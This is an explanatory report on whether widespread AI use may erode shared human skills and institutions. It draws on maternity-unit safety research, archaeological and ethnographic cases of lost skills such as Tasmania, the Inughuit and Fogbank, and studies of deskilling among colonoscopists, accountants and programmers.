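# How AI use may erode shared human skills and institutions

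## What are collective competences, and how could AI use erode them?

A collective competence is an ability that a group has through its members' skills, their division of work, and their ways of teaching and correcting one another. Surgical teams, newspapers, court systems and the volunteers who write Wikipedia all have such abilities. Since AI systems that write, program and reason came into wide use in the early 2020s, researchers in medicine, economics, education and philosophy have asked whether these abilities will last if many people hand their work and judgement to AI. Most of the measurements so far are of individuals, so conclusions about groups need further argument.

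The maternity unit at Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, shows how a group can have a competence that its members do not have individually. It handles about 6,500 births a year, and its rates of birth complications are among the lowest in the published British figures. To find out why, Liberati, Tarrant and colleagues (2019), in *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, observed staff for about 143 hours, in 2014–15 and again in 2017, and interviewed clinicians and managers. Their account does not involve AI, so it is useful for clarifying the concepts before considering AI's effects.

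Many of the abilities they saw belong to individuals. A midwife can stitch a tear, and an obstetrician who can run through the drill for a cardiac arrest in labour would take that ability along to another hospital. Other abilities depend on the unit and would stay behind. When a newly qualified midwife said that she had never done any suturing, the midwife coordinator told her to stitch the next small tear herself and to fetch the coordinator to watch. Such training takes a senior with time to spare, a supply of easy cases, and a custom of giving them to beginners. On another occasion, a registrar (a doctor still in specialist training) saw a visiting consultant pulling on a baby's head and told him to stop. When he went on, the registrar pushed him gently aside and delivered the baby. This took the registrar's own skill, but also a unit where staff expected one another to speak up. The department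 could also revise its own standards. Staff followed their results on a shared dashboard, and seniors encouraged junior doctors to investigate whatever looked wrong. The unit also had secretaries observe a ward round, and when they found it badly organised, the consultant treated this as a chance to improve.

Two further facts suggest that the unit's safety depends on more than the skills of individual staff. Southmead's staff rehearse emergencies together every year in PROMPT, a course the hospital developed in 2000. When hospitals in an Australian state adopted the course, their gains were modest compared with Southmead's. And by 2017 Liberati and colleagues saw the unit's own safety habits weakening, although the course had continued as before. They linked this to severe staff shortages, tight budgets, harder cases and a deteriorating building, and did not list a decline in clinicians'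 skill. The study covers only one unit, which the researchers chose because it did well, and two of them held senior posts there, so it is better evidence of what a collective competence looks like than of how many injuries it prevents.

### The basic terms

Obstetrics is a practice, meaning a shared activity with its own standards of good work, which people learn by taking part. At Southmead Hospital, a midwife coordinator asked a roomful of colleagues to step out before a consultant examined a woman in pain. She was upholding a standard of the practice, though no table of outcomes would record it. An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and norms through which people act together. The medical profession, with its ranks, its licences and its duty to answer for mistakes, is an institution, and it would carry on even if a single organisation such as Southmead closed.

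A practice includes some tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working alongside one another and cannot fully write down. Southmead's staff learned how to seat a mask on a newborn's face, and how fast to squeeze the air bag, by trying it on a mannequin while others watched. The midwife coordinators also knew tacitly which colleagues could cope with what, and moved people around the wards accordingly. Such knowledge of colleagues loses most of its value once those colleagues change.

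*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives two senses of deskilling. For a person or group, it means losing a skill they once had. In a 2025 study described in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, for example, doctors accustomed to AI found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without it. For a job, deskilling means that the work comes to require less skill. A clerk who once worked out tax by hand and now types figures into a program has a deskilled job, whether or not the clerk can still do the sums.

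Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The term is recent and comes from medicine. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, applies it to dental students who have AI produce their diagnoses and treatment plans before trying to produce their own. These students may appear fluent but be unfit to treat a patient alone. Quinn grants that the argument is so far mainly theoretical, drawing on the psychology of learning and early results from outside the clinic. Never-skilling can also affect experienced clinicians. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with decades of experience may have little grasp of a particular presentation, and so be something of a novice in treating it. The same medical literature adds a third risk, mis-skilling, in which people learn a wrong pattern of reasoning from an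 AI system's errors.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. The staff at Southmead did it with a whiteboard showing the state of every woman in labour, so that nobody had to keep track of the whole ward from memory. Nothing was lost by this, which suggests that offloading is not harmful in itself. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, observe that earlier aids to thought, from writing to computers, often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, without any general decline. They think generative AI is different because it can take over explaining, weighing evidence and recommending, which are the activities through which people learn to judge. But the effect depends on what people hand over, and habits differ. In a 2026 interview with JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, the researcher Turner reported deskilling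 where AI replaces effort and some signs of improvement where it demands effort.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure independent performance, which is how well people do a task when they no longer have the AI. For a radiologist, this might be the share of tumours she finds with the software switched off.

### Why good work can hide a loss

A finished piece of work shows what a person and a tool can do together. If the tool improves faster than the person's skill declines, the work keeps getting better, and anyone who looks only at the work will miss the decline. Supervisors face this problem when they assess students. A sound treatment plan used to be fair evidence that a student could reason about treatment, because students could hardly produce one otherwise. Now that AI can help produce the plan, it is weak evidence. Quinn cites a systematic review of AI help in finding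 tooth decay on X-rays, which found some improvement in detection but little sign of durable learning. The evidence for both findings was of very low certainty. Quinn favours keeping some examinations in which students have no AI.

Employers seldom have a reason to run such tests, since they want the work done and AI is available to help. Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University told Communications of the ACM that deskilling will be "visible only in hindsight". That is a fair description of what happens if nobody tests for it, but it may be too pessimistic, because institutions could test for it now.

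A fall in individual skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collective loss, so even careful tests of individuals don't establish how able the group is. Suppose two doctors read every scan and each independently misses 10% of tumours. Together they miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both come to defer to the same AI system, which misses 4%, each doctor does better than before, but the department's miss rate rises from 1% to 4% because the second reader repeats the first reader's mistakes. Suppose instead that each doctor's unaided miss rate rises to 15%, but the department uses the hours AI has saved to add a third independent reader. The department then misses only about 0.34% of tumours (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0034). These numbers are hypothetical, but the same logic applies to any group that relies on people checking one another.

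Research on medical teams also suggests that a team's competence depends on more than its members' individual skills. *Collaborative clinical reasoning*, a review of how clinicians think together, describes professionals who would be considered incompetent alone but form a competent team by sharing what they know. *Development of individual competencies and team performance in interprofessional ward rounds* reports on a training ward in Heidelberg where assessors scored both individuals and teams. At the first measurement, only one individual score correlated significantly with a team score. At the second, a few did, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.60. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for about a quarter of the variation. These figures are rough because each measurement had only 32 observations. Wagner, Dubé and Gomez-Garibello (2020), in *It takes a team*, call individual skill necessary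 but insufficient for the best care, so these findings don't imply that a profession could keep functioning if its members lost their skills wholesale.

The evidence also leans towards individuals because schools and licensing bodies examine people one at a time. Langlois (2020) notes in *Collective competence* that education and health services often value individual performance above team performance. Groups are also harder to measure, since a trainee's results, according to studies in the review *Beyond Individualism and Independence*, often can't be separated from the influence of the supervisor, the hospital system and the patients.

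### Four routes to a collective loss

People who delegate a task to AI may stop practising it. *Ontological deskilling* argues that physicians who do this lose chances to repeat the task, be corrected and consolidate what they know, as their work shifts from doing to supervising. The loss becomes collective if most members of a group stop practising the same task at the same time, so that no one can take over when the tool fails or notice that it has gone wrong. To measure individual loss, researchers would test the same people without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Measuring collective loss requires testing the group, for example by observing how a whole department copes during an outage or counting how many errors planted in the AI's output its staff catch between them.

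Novices may stop learning from experts. The small tear that the Southmead coordinator gave to the new midwife was useful because it was easy, and organisations often give easy work to AI first. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that senior engineers often work faster and better with AI, but that the same systems can harm younger workers, who benefit from working with senior colleagues. Even if no one loses any skill, the profession may have too few people able to teach novices by the time today's experts retire. That would be a case of lock-in, a state that persists after its original causes have gone because it has become hard to leave. To show that this is happening, researchers would need to find that juniors get fewer tasks alongside seniors where AI spreads, that AI rather than a weak job market is the reason, and that those juniors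 later perform worse without AI than earlier cohorts did at the same stage. The last finding would take years to establish.

People may stop contributing to public knowledge. Wikipedia and open question-and-answer sites are knowledge commons, which many people contribute to and anyone can use. A programmer who solves an obscure fault and posts the solution helps strangers who will never pay her. Economists call this a learning externality, an unrewarded benefit to others from one person's effort to learn. If she gets the answer privately from an AI system instead, she is better off, but there is no posted solution for others to find. A drop in visits to such a site would be weak evidence of this loss, as would a drop in duplicate questions. Stronger evidence would be a fall in new and useful contributions that was steeper on subjects where AI gives good answers than on comparable subjects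 where it does not, and that other public sources did not offset.

Institutions may hand over to AI the judgement that justified them. People accept a verdict they dislike partly because a judge heard both sides and gave reasons, and because a higher court can overrule her. A judge who signs whatever an AI system drafts still issues a verdict with reasons, but much of the judgement behind it is no longer hers. This could happen without any rise in wrong verdicts. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University, also in Communications of the ACM, argues that some decisions affecting other people must stay with humans, who have to be able to account for what they do. The number of judges or professors who use AI is a poor measure of this loss, since someone can use AI to check a citation without handing over any judgement. Better measures would be how often officials depart from the AI's recommendation,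 whether they can defend a decision under questioning, and whether the institution still finds its own errors and changes its rules as a result. Theories of alienation address a further question, whether people lose something even when the decisions are good. Alienation here means a broken or distorted relation between people and something that should be their own.

### How much people use AI, and for what

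All four routes depend on how many people delegate and how much they can delegate. According to Gallup's workplace tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of employees in the United States used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, and 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. But in May, 14% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In a November Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that most people who use AI frequently see no change in collaboration or mental effort. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI has already made colleagues collaborate less. It is weaker evidence about skill, because people who always have the tool available have few chances to notice which skills they have lost.

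AI capability has grown faster than workplace habits have changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, that length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models do less well at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research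 acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, double the rate in March, which still leaves plenty for people to do. Despite these limits, people may still delegate judgement to AI. A tired examiner with forty essays to mark, for example, may accept an AI system's grades because they are plausible and ready, well before anyone has shown that they are right.

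## Have societies lost shared skills before?

Groups have sometimes lost skills that were still useful to them. The best-documented cases come from small, isolated communities and one secretive branch of engineering, so they are imperfect guides to what would happen in a large, literate society. In other cases, people feared losses that turned out to be slight.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

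Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the islanders had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that the Tasmanians had once had some of the missing tools and lost the ability to make them. Its clearest evidence is bone tools. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

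His explanation does not require anyone to have become less intelligent. Suppose that in each generation N learners all try to copy the most skilled person alive. Most of them end up worse than the person they copied, typically by an amount α. But their guesses about what the expert is doing vary, with a spread β, and a few learners surpass the expert by luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of those. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. From these assumptions Henrich derives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

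Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z̄ is average skill, ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The first term is the skill lost in copying, and the second is the skill gained by copying lucky learners.

For a skill that is hard to copy, with illustrative values of α = 7 and β = 1, average skill rises by about 0.48 per generation with 1,000 learners and falls by about 0.21 with 500. Below about 616 learners, each generation is slightly worse than the last, even though everyone still learns from the best person available. An easier skill, with α = 5, needs only about 83 learners, so a community that shrank from 1,000 to 500 would keep improving at easy skills while losing hard ones. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. It would also explain why lost skills did not come back. Someone may occasionally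 have reinvented one, but too few people were learning it for the improvement to last.

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 effective learners when Europeans arrived. But he had no measurements of α or β for any tool, so his model can show only that such a loss is possible, not that a particular tool would be lost.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics dispute Henrich's account of Tasmania. Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the islanders' tools were adequate for their work, and that skills more likely lapsed because people changed how they got their food. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. This is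 easier than weaving baskets or building bark canoes, which the Tasmanians continued to do. If Henrich were right, they should have lost the harder skills first.

Henrich's partial answer is that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived on similar prey in a colder place and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. This makes it hard to explain the Tasmanian toolkit by climate. But it doesn't show that the Tasmanians lost these things, and Henrich allows that they may never have had some of them.

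The other dispute is over the assumption that learners copy the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. They also report simulations in which population size has no effect on skill if everyone copies a parent or everyone copies the majority. Henrich had already answered a version of this objection, from Read, in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). He argued that his assumption was conservative, since people who can't find the best teacher will lose a skill even sooner. That is a fair reply on whether skill would decline, but it doesn't show that the number of learners drives the decline, which was the point at issue.

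The 2004 paper already contains a better reply. If learners copy the best person only a proportion p of the time, and otherwise copy a parent, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p, which slows change but leaves the break-even number the same. This result holds only if children copy their parents with no average loss, a condition implicit in the equation because it gives no change when p is zero. If they do lose something, the break-even number rises as p falls, and learning from parents matters a good deal.

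Comparisons between societies have not settled whether larger populations have more complex culture. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside a rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two of them showed the predicted link. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues object that the studies that found no link used census figures, when the number that matters is everyone who shares know-how, including across group boundaries. They also cite laboratory experiments in which the size and connectedness of a group affected how much skill it built up. In their *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen and colleagues said they had never denied outright that population size is relevant, and were disputing its use to explain the archaeological record.

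Tasmania is a weak example of collective skill loss. The proposed mechanism is more credible because it has some experimental support and requires only that people copy skills imperfectly and prefer to learn from skilled teachers, both of which are fairly common.

### The kayak in northwest Greenland

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland are a firmer case. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 reported that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. According to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered that kayaks existed but had no one to teach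 them how to make one and no example to copy.

Then, in about 1862, a party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in Canada. One of them, still alive in 1903, told the ethnographer Knud Rasmussen that they had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear fish and make snow houses with long entrance tunnels. The newcomers adopted the Inughuit sledge because it was better than their own. Boyd and colleagues note that the Inughuit adopted the tools at once and that their numbers then grew, which is good evidence that they had not abandoned the tools as useless. Their new kayaks also resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that the skill came from the visitors and not from memory.

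The epidemic explanation is doubtful, at least with that date. Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that the bows, leisters and kayaks were already gone when Europeans first met the Inughuit in the late 1810s. They place the loss during a long period of isolation between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated antler pieces from a kayak found in the region and concluded that people there had used kayaks until shortly before the colonial period. An earlier epidemic could still be to blame, but nobody has shown there was one. Either way, the community went without a skill it badly needed for at least forty years, and probably longer.

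The Inughuit got the skill back largely by luck. According to *Living in an oasis* (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues, 2018), the migrants' leader, Qillarsuaq, had left southern Baffin Island after a killing and fled north after a second one. Only about 16 of the migrants arrived, and the Inughuit numbered perhaps a hundred at the time.

### Know-how in nuclear weapons work

Large states with archives can lose know-how too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge as well as on physics. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". For a state that wanted them again, rebuilding them would be closer to reinventing them than to following a recipe. In an article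 for The Independent, they write that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project expected the bomb's design to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, which American and British submarines carry on Trident missiles. It had made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped, and it discovered the loss when it set out to refurbish the warheads. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, as saying that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The loss delayed the refurbishment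 by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost, according to a Sunday Herald report that the blogger djtechnocrat (2009) reposted.

The laboratories did recover the process, and the key was an impurity. According to Los Alamos's own 2009 account, the original makers had not realised that the impurity mattered, and modern cleaning methods had been removing it. No one had ever known this, so the loss was not quite one of tacit knowledge. The impurity had come with the old materials and equipment, and neither a full manual nor a retired chemist could have explained its role. Fogbank therefore supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that restarting can be more like reinvention than copying. It also shows that such a loss is much milder for a rich organisation that still employs people with closely related skills. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns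 against the weapons programme, makes this point more sharply, arguing that officials had used the loss to call for new warheads when restarting production took only some effort.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now runs a research centre to preserve weapons knowledge and has changed how it teaches the subject. But Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. On that view, losing weapons knowledge is a benefit.

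### Finding the way on the ice

Unlike in the previous two cases, a new tool pushed out an old skill in Igloolik, an Inuit community in the Canadian Arctic that Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs describe in *Satellite Culture* (2005). Hunters had long found their way using the wind, stars, currents, hardened snowdrifts aligned by the prevailing wind, and landmarks whose names everyone knew. Young people learned this by travelling with older relatives. From the 1990s, hunters also began to carry satellite navigation receivers. These were useful, especially to walrus hunters caught in fog at sea, and beginners needed very little instruction to use them.

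But such a receiver points straight at the destination and doesn't warn of thin ice on the way. Its batteries also fail in the cold. A traveller who relies on it can make the trip without learning the land, and has less reason to go with an elder or ask one for advice. Aporta and Higgs don't attribute all of this to the receivers. Snowmobiles had already shortened journeys, leaving less time for looking and teaching, and experienced hunters tended to use satellite navigation to supplement what they knew. The evidence comes from fieldwork and interviews, not from tests of how well people navigate unaided, so it is stronger evidence of a change in how people learn than of a fall in skill.

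In Henrich's model, N is the number of people trying to learn a skill. A convenient tool can reduce N without an epidemic or a rising sea, even while the population stays the same or grows.

### Alarms that proved mild or mistaken

The best-known early warning about a tool for thinking is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that readers will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back.

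Thamus was probably right about memory in a narrow sense, since few people in literate societies can recite an epic. He was wrong about wisdom, at least as a general forecast, because readers could compare texts, find contradictions and build on the work of people they had never met. Schools also developed, where teachers answered the questions that books could not. This doesn't show that every such worry is foolish, because writing turned out well partly because people kept arguing about what they read.

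Pocket calculators are a better test, because researchers measured their effects. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 studies in a 1986 meta-analysis. In most grades, the average pupil who used a calculator alongside ordinary lessons became better at paper-and-pencil work. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found gains in calculation and problem-solving when pupils had calculators in lessons and in tests. When pupils had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered their skills.

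The fear that calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic was therefore largely mistaken. But most pupils in these studies were still being taught arithmetic, and the one warning sign appeared at an age when many were still mastering it. The findings are weak evidence of what would happen if schools gave calculators to beginners and stopped teaching arithmetic.

### What makes a loss costly

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how many people were still learning the skill. Millions of people kept learning arithmetic because schools required it, even though adults used calculators. No one learned to make Fogbank for years because the government had stopped producing it. Counting the people who had once learned each skill would not have revealed this difference.

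Written records help less than one might expect in recovering a lost skill. They helped the Fogbank engineers, who had the training to understand them, but nobody had thought to record one thing the engineers needed. A community that no longer practised related skills would get much less from the same records.

Losing a skill can be harmless when there is a dependable substitute. Hardly anyone can now use a slide rule or a table of logarithms, but engineering has not suffered, because calculators do the same job better and are easy to replace. A satellite receiver is a less complete substitute for the older skill of finding one's way, because it is most likely to fail in severe cold, far from help, when that skill would be most useful. The harm from losing a skill therefore depends on both how often the substitute fails and whether it fails when people need the skill.

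How long a loss lasts depends on contact with other groups. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who found in the early twentieth century that people in the Torres Islands in the Pacific no longer knew how to build seagoing canoes and used crude bamboo rafts instead. The Inughuit regained the skill of building kayaks because Baffin Islanders, who still built them, happened to come. If every group adopted the same tool and stopped teaching the same skill at about the same time, contact would do little to restore it, because neighbours can only restore a skill they have kept.

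## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when they work with AI?

Losing a skill (deskilling) and failing to gain one (never-skilling) require different tests. To detect a loss, researchers can compare how people perform without AI now with how the same people performed before it arrived. To detect failed learning, they can teach something new to two groups, give AI to only one, and test both without it afterwards. Most of the evidence on loss comes from medicine, where hospitals already record doctors' performance, while most of the evidence on learning comes from schools and short online experiments.

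### Colonoscopy in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. Several companies now sell AI systems that analyze the video and mark suspicious areas on the screen.

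Four Polish centres began using such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations in the later period to give doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −10.5 to −1.6 percentage points, so the data fit a small decline about as well as a severe one.

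In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of AI. One large change was the suspension of Poland's national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and for more than a third of patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

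The results from the AI-on days add to the doubt. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% the doctors had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. Alternatively, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case part of the fall on AI-off days had nothing to do with the doctors. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may also have contributed, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall.

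Even if the decline is real, it may not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such doctors might do as well as ever if they concentrated. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were putting less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals make sure that doctors can still work when the AI is absent or wrong. Such a shift is plausible, but the Polish data offer little support for it. Better judgement might have led doctors to find more advanced adenomas per examination, but the number was almost the same in both periods. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as designed to generate hypotheses,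 which seems right.

### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. At least two other studies are relevant, and neither found a decline in skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it throughout. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 4,712 cases. To detect lasting changes in performance, they kept a running tally of each group of doctors' successes and failures and looked for changes in its slope. Doctors who started with a detection rate of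 at least 25% improved over time even in the rooms without AI, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

Three years is a much better test than three months, but doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide some loss due to AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

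In February 2026 the same journal published an exchange about the Japanese doctors' findings. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that the doctors found more large adenomas and invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in the *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. They thought differences between the patients were a more likely explanation, since the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a doctor would be unlikely to miss one because of AI. Henry and East had put the cancer rate without AI at more than double the rate with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, it was slightly less than double, and chance alone would produce a gap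 that large about three times in a hundred. The percentages in the exchange seem to be shares of all the growths found, which would make the difference look larger than it was for patients.

Okumura's team has the stronger argument, but both sides accept that nobody yet knows whether a higher detection rate with AI prevents more cancers. This uncertainty also affects the Polish result, because if AI mainly changes how many tiny growths doctors notice, a fall in the detection rate could exaggerate the harm to patients.

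The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has the clearest design of the three. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then to 36.3%, although this last figure was no better than the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

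The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one remains possible. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them were still gaining experience during the study, which could have offset a loss.

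Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their performance didn't decline. Timing therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the suspension of Polish screening may explain much of the rest.

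*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned with AI from the start later had better quality measures than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so this is a hint at most. The evidence that AI makes experienced colonoscopists worse is also weak. All of this evidence concerns a narrow tool that points things out on a screen, while the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove. Doctors would get much less practice with a system that did the whole task.

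### Accountants who lost their software

An older case comes closer to full delegation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, the company had used a specialised, non-AI program to track its fixed assets (such as equipment) and calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 it replaced this program with a general accounting system that did not automate those calculations, so the accountants had to do them by hand, typically in a spreadsheet.

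Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes workers who found, after a program they used was withdrawn, that they had lost some of their expertise and forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Neither they nor their managers had needed to notice this while the program was running. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call such a loss latent and see the software's withdrawal as a rare chance to observe one.

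The evidence is 18 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked for the software's supplier. Only two of the employees in the first round of interviews handled fixed assets directly. No one tested the accountants before the program arrived or while they used it. They also disliked the change, which had given them more work and an unfamiliar system, so some of their difficulty may have had little to do with forgetting. Still, unlike the colonoscopy studies, this case involves a company that handed over a whole process for years and then lost the tool.

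A later case study of accounting, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), suggests how this can happen. As people rely more on automation, they and their organisation become complacent. Workers then pay less attention to what the system is doing, to whether its output is right and to maintaining their own competence. As they become less competent, they have more reason to rely on the system, and the cycle repeats. This account comes from a single case, so it is a hypothesis about other workplaces. But it may explain why doctors who must examine every bowel themselves might keep skills that accountants who only receive a finished report do not.

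### Learning a new programming library

The evidence that people fail to gain skills is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before, for making a program do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with written instructions. Half of them also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the material without AI.

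Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for a single session, and chance alone would produce one this large only about once in a hundred times. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance, although the four people who ran out of time on the second task were all working without AI.

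Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
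| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
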